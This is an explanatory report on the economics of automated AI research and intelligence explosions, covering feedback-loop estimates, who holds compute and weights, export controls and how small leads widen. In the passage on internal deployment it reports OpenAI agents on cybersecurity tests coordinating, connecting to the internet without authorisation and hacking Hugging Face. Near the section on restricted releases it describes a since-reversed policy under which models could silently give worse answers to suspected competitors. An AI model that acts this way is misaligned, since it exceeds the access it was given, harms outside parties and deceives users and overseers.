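*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this process. In the model, better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI work is already plentiful, making it cheaper adds little, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks. With the lambda and beta values from Chan and colleagues' example and an elasticity of 0.5, each doubling of software quality would have to reduce that share by about 22 percent for progress to keep accelerating.

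Nobody has measured how quickly the share is shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that covers both software and hardware. It found that an explosion is possible in principle even if some tasks resist automation, provided AI takes over research in both areas fast enough. But this result is mathematical, and there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow research.

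The gains from early AI agents may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low branches. If agents quickly find all the easy improvements to an algorithm, progress jumps, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", and then slows until a better agent arrives. Even a better agent can at most double the speed of code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its possible efficiency.

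METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further one percent improvement took a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised record, and they made only small contributions. Few easy improvements remained, so the test is a better measure of whether agents can sustain progress than of how much they can add at first.

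### The length of each cycle

In Chan and colleagues' example, doublings become so fast that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He traces the problem to an assumption that improvements feed back into research instantly.

Each trip around the loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. For software to improve without limit by a fixed date, the loop would have to run infinitely many times before then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. If the generation time has any minimum, even an hour, growth can be extremely fast but never infinite.

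How long each cycle of improvement takes depends on what is being improved. An AI system might redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a new chipmaking method can take decades. Ord expects the fastest cycles to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

The most important delay for software is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. If developers could put improved AI researchers to work only once every three months, and the other figures in Chan and colleagues' example stayed the same, progress would still reach ten times its original pace after about 27 months, up from 17.

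Developers can shorten the wait by improving a model further after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability sooner. It is unclear how much either could help.

Ord thinks an explosion might have several phases. Progress would speed up as AI replaced slower human work, then settle at a high but steady growth rate once the generation time could fall no further. Later it would level off as software approached a limit, perhaps set by the available chips, the basic design of the models or a lack of training data. That limit could be well below the highest intelligence physically possible.

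### Data

AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet to train their systems, but after 2028 the supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems more capable than they are.

Developers have found a partial solution for mathematics and coding. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model learns from the result. AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training algorithm and measure whether it works better. In biology, equivalent feedback often requires laboratory work, which is slower and more expensive.

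AI could become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far less data, and progress could then spread to other fields.

### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of *r* describe what would happen after AI took over all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, consider the present, when people still do much of the work. They ask whether the loop is already strong enough that progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing.

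Some researchers divide the feedback loop between AI research and AI into steps. For each step, they estimate the percentage change in output when the input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying these estimates gives the strength of the whole loop, which sustains acceleration if the product is above 1.

Two of the three numbers come from past data. First, the returns to research effort are about 1. Second, when algorithms become three times as efficient, a model trained with the same compute scores about seven points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

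The third number, how much each point adds to research effort, is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since it launched its coding agent in February 2025, so a fourfold gain comes to about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit; a twofold gain would come to about 4 percent a point. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

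A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress, so this conclusion is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The finding shows that progress sped up while Anthropic was adding resources, but not that it would keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding them.

Fairly small revisions to the inputs could change the conclusion. If *r* were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent per point, slightly below the 9 percent estimate. The two studies define research effort differently, so the comparison is only rough.

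The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and later models probably added more per point than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, enough to pass the original threshold.

The loop's strength also depends on how much a company spends on running AI researchers. If it spends little, making them better can't add much to its total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that a one-point gain is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Even at the top of that range, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but AI companies have not published how they divide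 their research budgets among staff, experiments and AI researchers.

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the nine economists, calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They do not consider the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

Better AI could also strengthen the loop by bringing in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute and data to improve AI further. This route is slower because it requires building data centres, and it can meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

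### What AI researchers expect

Surveys show no consensus that an intelligence explosion is coming. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers about an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct, a result that had barely changed since 2016. Respondents had to assume that AI could already do the research, so their answers do not reflect doubts about whether it ever will.

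*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees generally expected AI to progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers.

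This split is hard to interpret. Researchers at the companies see unpublished results and use the newest systems, but they work for businesses with a stake in rapid progress. Twenty-five people are also too few to represent the field, and the interviews took place before the large increase in AI agent use in 2026.

AI researcher Nathan Lambert does not expect software alone to produce an explosion. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he argues that AI is getting better at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman at a few. He expects it to become far better than people at completing a coding task or finding a bug, but he thinks software development will still face largely the same constraints. His argument is strongest against forecasts that treat rising benchmark scores as a direct measure of research speed. It is weaker if AI also learns to choose experiments well, because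 the same compute would then produce more progress.

In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median for forecasters with strong track records was 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts may be compatible, since such a system could still have to wait for compute, data and training runs.

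## Who has access to the AI researchers

Better AI gives one actor power over another only if the other can't also use it. Access to a frontier model is rarely all or nothing. The developer trained the model, but another company may own the machines that run it. Customers use it on the developer's terms, and governments can restrict all three.

### Five parts of access

Different actors can hold different parts of access:

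- The model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model or modify it without asking.
- Enough compute to run many copies.
- Permission to use the most capable version.
- The knowledge needed to use it well, such as which problems to give it and how to check its answers.
- Legal authority to seize or direct any of the other four.

A small laboratory that downloads an open-weight model may have hardware to run only a few copies. Even OpenAI does not control all the compute that runs its models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the machines Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI models to its own customers may add around 25 percent to OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but does not operate those machines, so it may be unable to switch them to research.

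SpaceX has data centres that run another company's models, but it does not have the weights of those models. It owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre. Anthropic decides what its models do there, while SpaceX keeps the buildings and chips.

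Google let the first outside organisations use Gemini 4 Argon but did not give them its weights. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vetted these organisations, limited access to approved teams and prohibited sharing or reselling access.

Universities often have the knowledge to do AI research but lack the weights and compute needed to change a frontier model or train a new one. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski complains that the institutions behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get access to the systems built on them. This is overstated for ordinary use, since academics can pay for a commercial model like anyone else, but it is more accurate for research that requires those weights or that much compute.

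The US government has legal authority over machines it does not own. A rule that took effect in November 2026 lets it stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting American-designed chips to a Chinese company, even if the chips are already installed.

### Same model, ten times the compute

A state or company can run as many copies of a model as its compute allows, but it cannot copy its best human scientist, who may also leave for a rival.

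Suppose two countries each have 10,000 human researchers and equally good laboratories. Both then obtain the same AI model, which can do a human researcher's thinking. Country A has enough compute to run a million AI researchers, and Country B has enough to run 100,000. The two countries' researchers are equally good, but A now has roughly ten times as many.

A's advantage in research speed depends on what research needs besides thinking. If thinking is the only input and the exponent for duplicated work is 0.75, A makes progress 5.6 times as fast as B (10^0.75). But if laboratories are scarce and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and laboratories is 0.5, A is only about 15 percent faster. A has 100 times as much thinking as its human researchers supplied and B has 10 times as much, but at those levels both are short of laboratories.

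The compute gap therefore matters most for work that needs little equipment and is easy to divide. When searching for software flaws, A could assign each copy a different piece of code and examine nearly ten times as much in a day as B. In drug development, B would stay close behind until A built more laboratories.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI measures compute by converting different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter.

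The number of chips a company owns can differ from the number it uses to develop frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google and Meta use much of theirs to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each frontier developer used in December 2025 for research, training and running models.

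| Developer | H100 equivalents, median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

No developer on this list had close to a tenfold advantage over another. OpenAI's median is 2.8 times SpaceXAI's, which would make research about 2.2 times as fast if thinking were the only input and both had the same model. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. The ranking may also have changed since, because SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 to a competitor. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of around 300,000 H100s, about half as much compute as SpaceX's own AI division had been using.

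The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly a third of the chips sold. But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two companies together start with 20 percent of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI does not treat this as a forecast, and growth at that pace would soon require far more investment than today's economy could easily support.

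Differences between countries are larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. A separate Epoch AI estimate, which excludes smuggled chips, is that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, would add about 3 percentage points. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggled chips could be the majority of China's compute.

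By the median estimate, China's legal and smuggled chips total about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly as much as OpenAI alone used. If China's six leading AI companies divided all of these chips equally, each would have about a sixth of OpenAI's compute. Other companies use some of the chips, so a tenfold gap between OpenAI and a single Chinese developer is plausible. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would narrow the gap.

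### What export controls change

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain banned there, and Chinese manufacturers are far from replacing Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the necessary memory in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

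In January 2026 the US government loosened the controls for the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a 25 percent tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. But Beijing also restricts H200 imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has the same maximum computing speed as an H100, so admitting these chips would increase the compute that Chinese companies legally own by more than half.

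Export controls are therefore only part of the reason China has so little compute, though they may become a larger part if Beijing changes its mind. The American think tank CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia bought chips that Chinese companies were not allowed to own and sold those companies computing time. BIS, the US agency that administers export controls, issued a rule against this in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule also covers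 sales through intermediaries.

The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far fewer than the 1.7 million OpenAI used, but it could still support a sizeable research staff once AI is as good as an expert. If half of OpenAI's chips generated the 10 trillion tokens a day that Chan and colleagues assume, 750 chips would be enough for about 17,000 AI researchers. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group of data centres, so a company might also be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

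The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His reaction suggests that rented compute mattered a great deal. It is too early to know how well BIS can enforce the rule, because the agency must find out who ultimately uses a chip as well as who buys it.

### Internal deployment

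A developer has earlier and fuller access to its models than anyone else. Its staff can use a new model while outsiders are still using the previous one, and they can run it without the safeguards that make the public version refuse some requests. The company also decides how much compute its staff get. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving customers.

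Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use the AI systems most relevant to automated research internally first, so a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside seeing it. They find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they choose what to include.

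Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". The essay adds that the public might not notice even if the results were visible. Most people already can't keep up with AI's progress, so they may not recognise when it becomes much faster.

A company can have exclusive access to an AI system without fully controlling it or containing its effects. In July 2026 OpenAI assigned about 1,200 internal agents, which only it could access, to separate cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, connected to the internet without authorisation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

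### Restricted releases

Developers sometimes let a few outsiders use a model before everyone else. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first offered it only to approved cybersecurity teams. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google wanted to strengthen the model's safeguards before releasing it more widely. In early tests, Argon had found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. A criminal with the same model might have found it too, so Google had a good reason to give defenders access first.

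The head start lasted less than two weeks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general availability on 13 October. But the public can use less of the model's ability than Google can, because Argon refuses requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers when the model became the company's first to reach the "critical" level on its scale of cyber risk. Other customers could use Astra for ordinary work, but it would refuse their advanced cyber requests.

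Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Everyone else had to wait for these organisations to share the repairs.

Safety is a plausible reason for the restrictions in all three cases, and releasing the full capabilities to everyone at once might well have done more harm. Still, each restriction leaves a private company to decide who may use an important capability. Konwinski calls the result a "permissioned frontier". He cites an Anthropic policy under which its models could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Outside pressure can therefore work, but only once outsiders know about a restriction.

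### Reasons access may stay widespread

Frontier developers compete closely, so a company that withholds a model risks losing customers to a rival. Schenck (2026) notes in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models within days of Google's announcement. Customers also pay for the compute that developers need. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which let it secure more chips.

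Commercial pressure to sell access would weaken if AI researchers became valuable enough. A developer that expected a few months of faster research to put it far ahead might use its compute for research and accept lower sales. It could also sell last year's model and keep the newest one. Competition makes it costly to withhold everything, but it gives no company a strong reason to sell its best system immediately.

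Low prices also help outsiders. Google's introductory price for Argon was $10 per million tokens of output. Chan and colleagues allow 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, so a day's output would cost $5, plus a charge for whatever the model reads. The output for a million such days would cost $5 million, which many governments and large companies could afford. But they could not count on getting the capacity, because the developer may not have enough spare machines to sell them a million AI researchers at once.

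Open-weight models provide access that no developer can withdraw, though they trail the best closed models by some months. They are the strongest evidence against the idea that a few companies will control all the AI researchers. A government with its own data centres could run many copies. Compute is again the obstacle, since free weights do not reduce a tenfold gap in hardware.

Export controls could also reduce the supply of open-weight models. According to research described in the Indian Express, numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, stricter enforcement would slow some of the companies that now give their models away. This would increase the American lead over China but could also leave researchers in other countries more dependent on American companies.

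### Access under government pressure

A company may have the weights, compute and expertise but not be free to use them as it likes. Google takes part in a US government process that gives officials access to powerful models before release. BOL News describes the process as voluntary, but a company that needs government licences and contracts may find it hard to refuse.

The law can also change after a company has made its plans. Data centres in Southeast Asia rented chips to Chinese companies when this seemed legal. BIS now maintains that it has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review. Nvidia had American approval to sell H200s in China and sold $2.4 billion worth of that generation of chips there in one quarter. It then stopped shipping them in November, while members of Congress from both parties pressed for tighter controls. Nvidia gave no reason, so the role of political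 pressure is unknown.

Such authority alone does not give a government access to AI researchers. If it seized a model's weights, it would still need data centres to run copies of the model and people who knew how to use them. Engineers could resign or refuse to help, but this protection weakens as AI does more of the work, because the government could then continue the research with a small part of the staff.

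A government could also influence who has access without seizing anything. Chan and colleagues warn that it might use badly designed controls to slow research at every company except one it favoured. That company would appear to have the best access in the world, but it would depend on officials who could apply the same controls to it.

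## Why acceleration can widen a small lead

The leading AI developers are close together. In December 2025 OpenAI used less than three times as much compute as the smallest of its four main American rivals, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. For automated research to cause a sudden shift in power, a small lead has to become a large one. Accelerating progress could do this even if the follower matched each of the leader's advances after the same delay.

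### Time lag and capability gap

A lead can look different when measured in months, as a time lag, than when measured in ability, as a capability gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from difficult benchmarks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is the time lag. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, which makes the capability gap nine points.

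How large a gap goes with a given lag depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the follower repeats the leader's path *L* months later, and the leader's quality doubles every *D* months, the leader is

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as good as the follower. The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the lag. At a steady pace *D* never changes, so a constant lag means a constant ratio. If progress accelerates, doublings get shorter, more of them fit into the same lag, and the ratio grows. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a similar argument about economies, whose relative sizes stay the same if they all grow at one exponential rate but drift apart if growth keeps speeding up.

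### A lead of 4.5 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a 17-month path on which AI software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Suppose a follower with the same hardware starts the same path 4.5 months after the leader. In the table, software quality at the start of the path is 1.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's software | Follower's software | Ratio | Ratio if every doubling took 4.5 months |
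|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 64 | 8.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 17 | 512 | 17 | 30 | 2 |

The leader is twice as good when the follower starts and about 30 times as good after 17 months, because by then almost five doublings fit into 4.5 months. If the doubling time were constant, the ratio would stay at two.

With a 30-fold advantage in software, the leader can run 30 times as many AI researchers on the same hardware, or fewer but better ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 30-fold gain would then add about 22 points, almost the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

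This calculation shows how a model behaves and is not a forecast. It assumes that the returns to research effort (*r*) stay well above 1 and that neither side runs short of compute for experiments. If *r* were exactly 1, the ratio would stay at two, and if *r* were below 1, it would shrink. So a small lead grows this way only if the feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating.

Small differences in the lag matter too. With a lag of one month, the leader would be about 1.15 times as good as the follower at the start and 3.4 times as good after 17 months.

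### If the follower does not simply repeat the leader's path

A real follower could advance faster than one that repeats the leader's path, because copying is often easier than inventing. It knows which approach worked and can skip most of the failures. Forethought gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. The announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more compute to answer, and Forethought argues that this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

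The lag could also stay the same. Even a company that knows exactly what to build has to assemble the data and train the model. If those steps took as long as before while the leader accelerated, the follower would remain 4.5 months behind.

The lag could also grow, because the leader may have more compute, or may stop publishing its methods and keep its best models for internal use. If the follower in the example improves only half as fast as the leader did at the same level of quality, then after 17 months the lag has grown from 4.5 months to almost 11.

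| What happens to the lag | Lag after 17 months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks in step with the doublings | 2 weeks | 2 times |
| Shrinks, but more slowly | 1 month | 3.4 times |
| Stays the same | 4.5 months | 30 times |
| Grows because the follower improves half as fast | 11 months | 180 times |

To keep the leader's advantage at a factor of two, the follower has to cut its lag ninefold, as much as the doubling time shrinks. If it cut its lag only from 4.5 months to three, it would appear to be gaining, but the leader would be about 15 times as good as the follower by month 17.

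### How quickly capabilities spread now

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

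The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In one part of the evaluation, models had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

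In another part, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. It also thinks the open models' scores were slightly too low because of its setup.

Open models look better when cost is included. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. If an older model can do the work, a follower with a limited budget might run many more copies than the time lag suggests.

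The leading companies are even closer to each other. In Epoch AI's data, Google took the top score among released models from OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI regained it in December, Google took it again in February 2026, and OpenAI regained it in March. Some of these changes may be noise, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the lead in December by only 0.3 points and the uncertainty interval for each score spans about ten. Either way, none of these companies had a secure lead in public models, and which one is ahead when AI takes over AI research may depend partly on the timing of its releases.

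Data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, also point to convergence. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the rating gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader more than doubled over the same period.

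Raman and colleagues also found that when a developer was ten points further behind its best rival in a category such as coding, its next release typically gained 4.8 more points in that category. This held for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to study. The researchers offer diminishing returns as one explanation, since a developer that is behind still has easier improvements left to make.

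But the ratings depend on what people notice. Two models can both answer everyday questions well while only one can run a research project, so ratings may converge even as the abilities of frontier models diverge. All these figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. If a company keeps its best model private for three months before release, its true lead is up to three months longer than the public data show.

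### Distillation and theft

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. When a company sells access to its model, rivals can ask it thousands of questions and train their own models on the answers. This is a fast way to catch up, but it works only on models that rivals can use, and it passes on only what those models will output.

A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, may show this limit. The institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome software that runs web page code, and recorded how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 and set a record for open-weight models, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This explanation would make sense if Moonshot had trained on answers from public versions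 of American models, which refuse many requests of this kind. Weaker training methods or less compute could also explain the result.

AISI had similarly cautioned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever observed. An average lag measured during periods of steadier progress may be a poor guide to how long it takes to copy a breakthrough.

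Stealing a model's weights would help a follower much more than distillation because the follower would get the model itself, including abilities the developer had kept from the public. The follower would catch up at once but could then fall behind again. In the example above, a follower that improves half as fast as the leader ends up 180 times behind. If it stole the leader's software 4.5 months before the end, it would end up about nine times behind instead.

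There is little public evidence on how often people try to steal frontier weights or how often they succeed. Forethought says that spies and hackers are hard to stop, but this is a general judgement rather than a finding about AI companies. One successful theft could end a lead that had looked stable in years of public data.

### Whether copying can keep up

Forethought expects technology to spread a great deal even if one country has far better AI than the rest. That country's companies would compete to sell AI services and new machines abroad, and buyers could take the machines apart to see how they work. Most of the world's factories and workers would be in other countries, so the leader's AI systems would earn the most by helping to make new products there. To stop the spread, the leader's government would have to block many sales that its own companies wanted to make.

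Leaks, spying and reverse engineering may do less to help laggards catch up, because they run at human speed. Suppose engineers need a year to take apart and copy a rival's product. If the rival is advancing a hundred times as fast as normal, the copy will be a century of ordinary progress out of date when it appears. Secrets may also become harder to obtain when AI does the research. Fewer people would know anything worth leaking, rivals couldn't bribe or hire away the AI systems doing the work, and a company with better AI might be better at keeping hackers out.

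The engineers copying the leader's products would have AI as well, but it would be an older generation, and the difference may be large. Someone copying a product starts with more clues than its inventor had, so AI that speeds up invention should speed up copying at least as much. But in a scenario like AI 2027, a developer six months behind might not have AI as good as the best human researchers even when the leader's software was improving a hundred times as fast as normal. The follower would copy faster than humans could without AI, but still too slowly to keep up.

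On the milder path in the worked example, the older generation would be good enough. If the time needed to copy the leader falls in proportion to the speed of the follower's own AI research, the lag shrinks from 4.5 months to two weeks and the leader stays only twice as good. So even though human spies are slow, the lead may not widen. That depends on whether followers can automate copying about as well as leaders automate invention, and whether the leader leaves them anything to copy.

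Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models both sources of a follower's progress. The follower gains *a* points a month from its own research, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader gains *v* points a month, the gap settles at

(*v* − *a*) / δ

because at that distance the follower improves exactly as fast as the leader. As an illustration, let the leader gain 2 points a month and the follower 0.4 from its own research, with copying closing 20 percent of the gap. The gap then settles at eight points and the lag at four months, which matches Epoch AI's averages for open models. The table shows where they would settle if progress became five times as fast.

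| What becomes five times as fast | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 points | 4 months |
| The leader's research | 48 points | 4.8 months |
| Both sides' research | 40 points | 4 months |
| Both sides' research, and copying | 8 points | 3.5 weeks |

Even if the follower's own research speeds up as much as the leader's, the gap grows fivefold unless copying speeds up too. Forethought says companies could instruct their AI systems not to help foreign companies copy new technology. If the follower depended on those systems, its copying might not speed up at all.

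Gan also distinguishes the time lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop all progress and still be ahead. Catching up takes longer than the lag suggests, because a follower that depends on copying has less left to copy as it gets closer. Gan takes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With these values, the model implies that about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead.

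These figures describe a scenario, and nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from diffusion, but they do show how much depends on it. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace when both have equally good AI. Copying can let such a follower catch up, but not overtake a leader that keeps working.

### Evidence that would settle it

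The best evidence would be how the lag changes when the frontier speeds up. If the leaders' pace doubled and the lag fell from four months to two, followers would be copying advances fast enough to keep the capability gap constant. If the lag stayed at four months, the capability gap would double. If the lag grew, especially for developers with little compute, time alone would not be enough for followers to catch up.

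Existing estimates show different trends. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months to four, a small change given the uncertainty in the scores, while AISI's estimate of the lag for cyberattacks fell. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing that the overall gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. These estimates all come from a period of fast but mostly steady progress. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, so the lag behind Anthropic could soon show whether acceleration widens a lead.

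Such a test needs the dates when companies first had a capability internally as well as the dates when they released it. If companies do most automated research privately, as Hyperdimensional predicts, public benchmarks could show a stable lag of a few months while the actual lag grew.

Comparing the capabilities that leaders sell with the ones they hold back would also help. If followers match new coding abilities within four months but take a year to match restricted cyber abilities, much of their progress probably depends on access to the leader's models. The result for Kimi K3 fits that pattern, but it is a single test.

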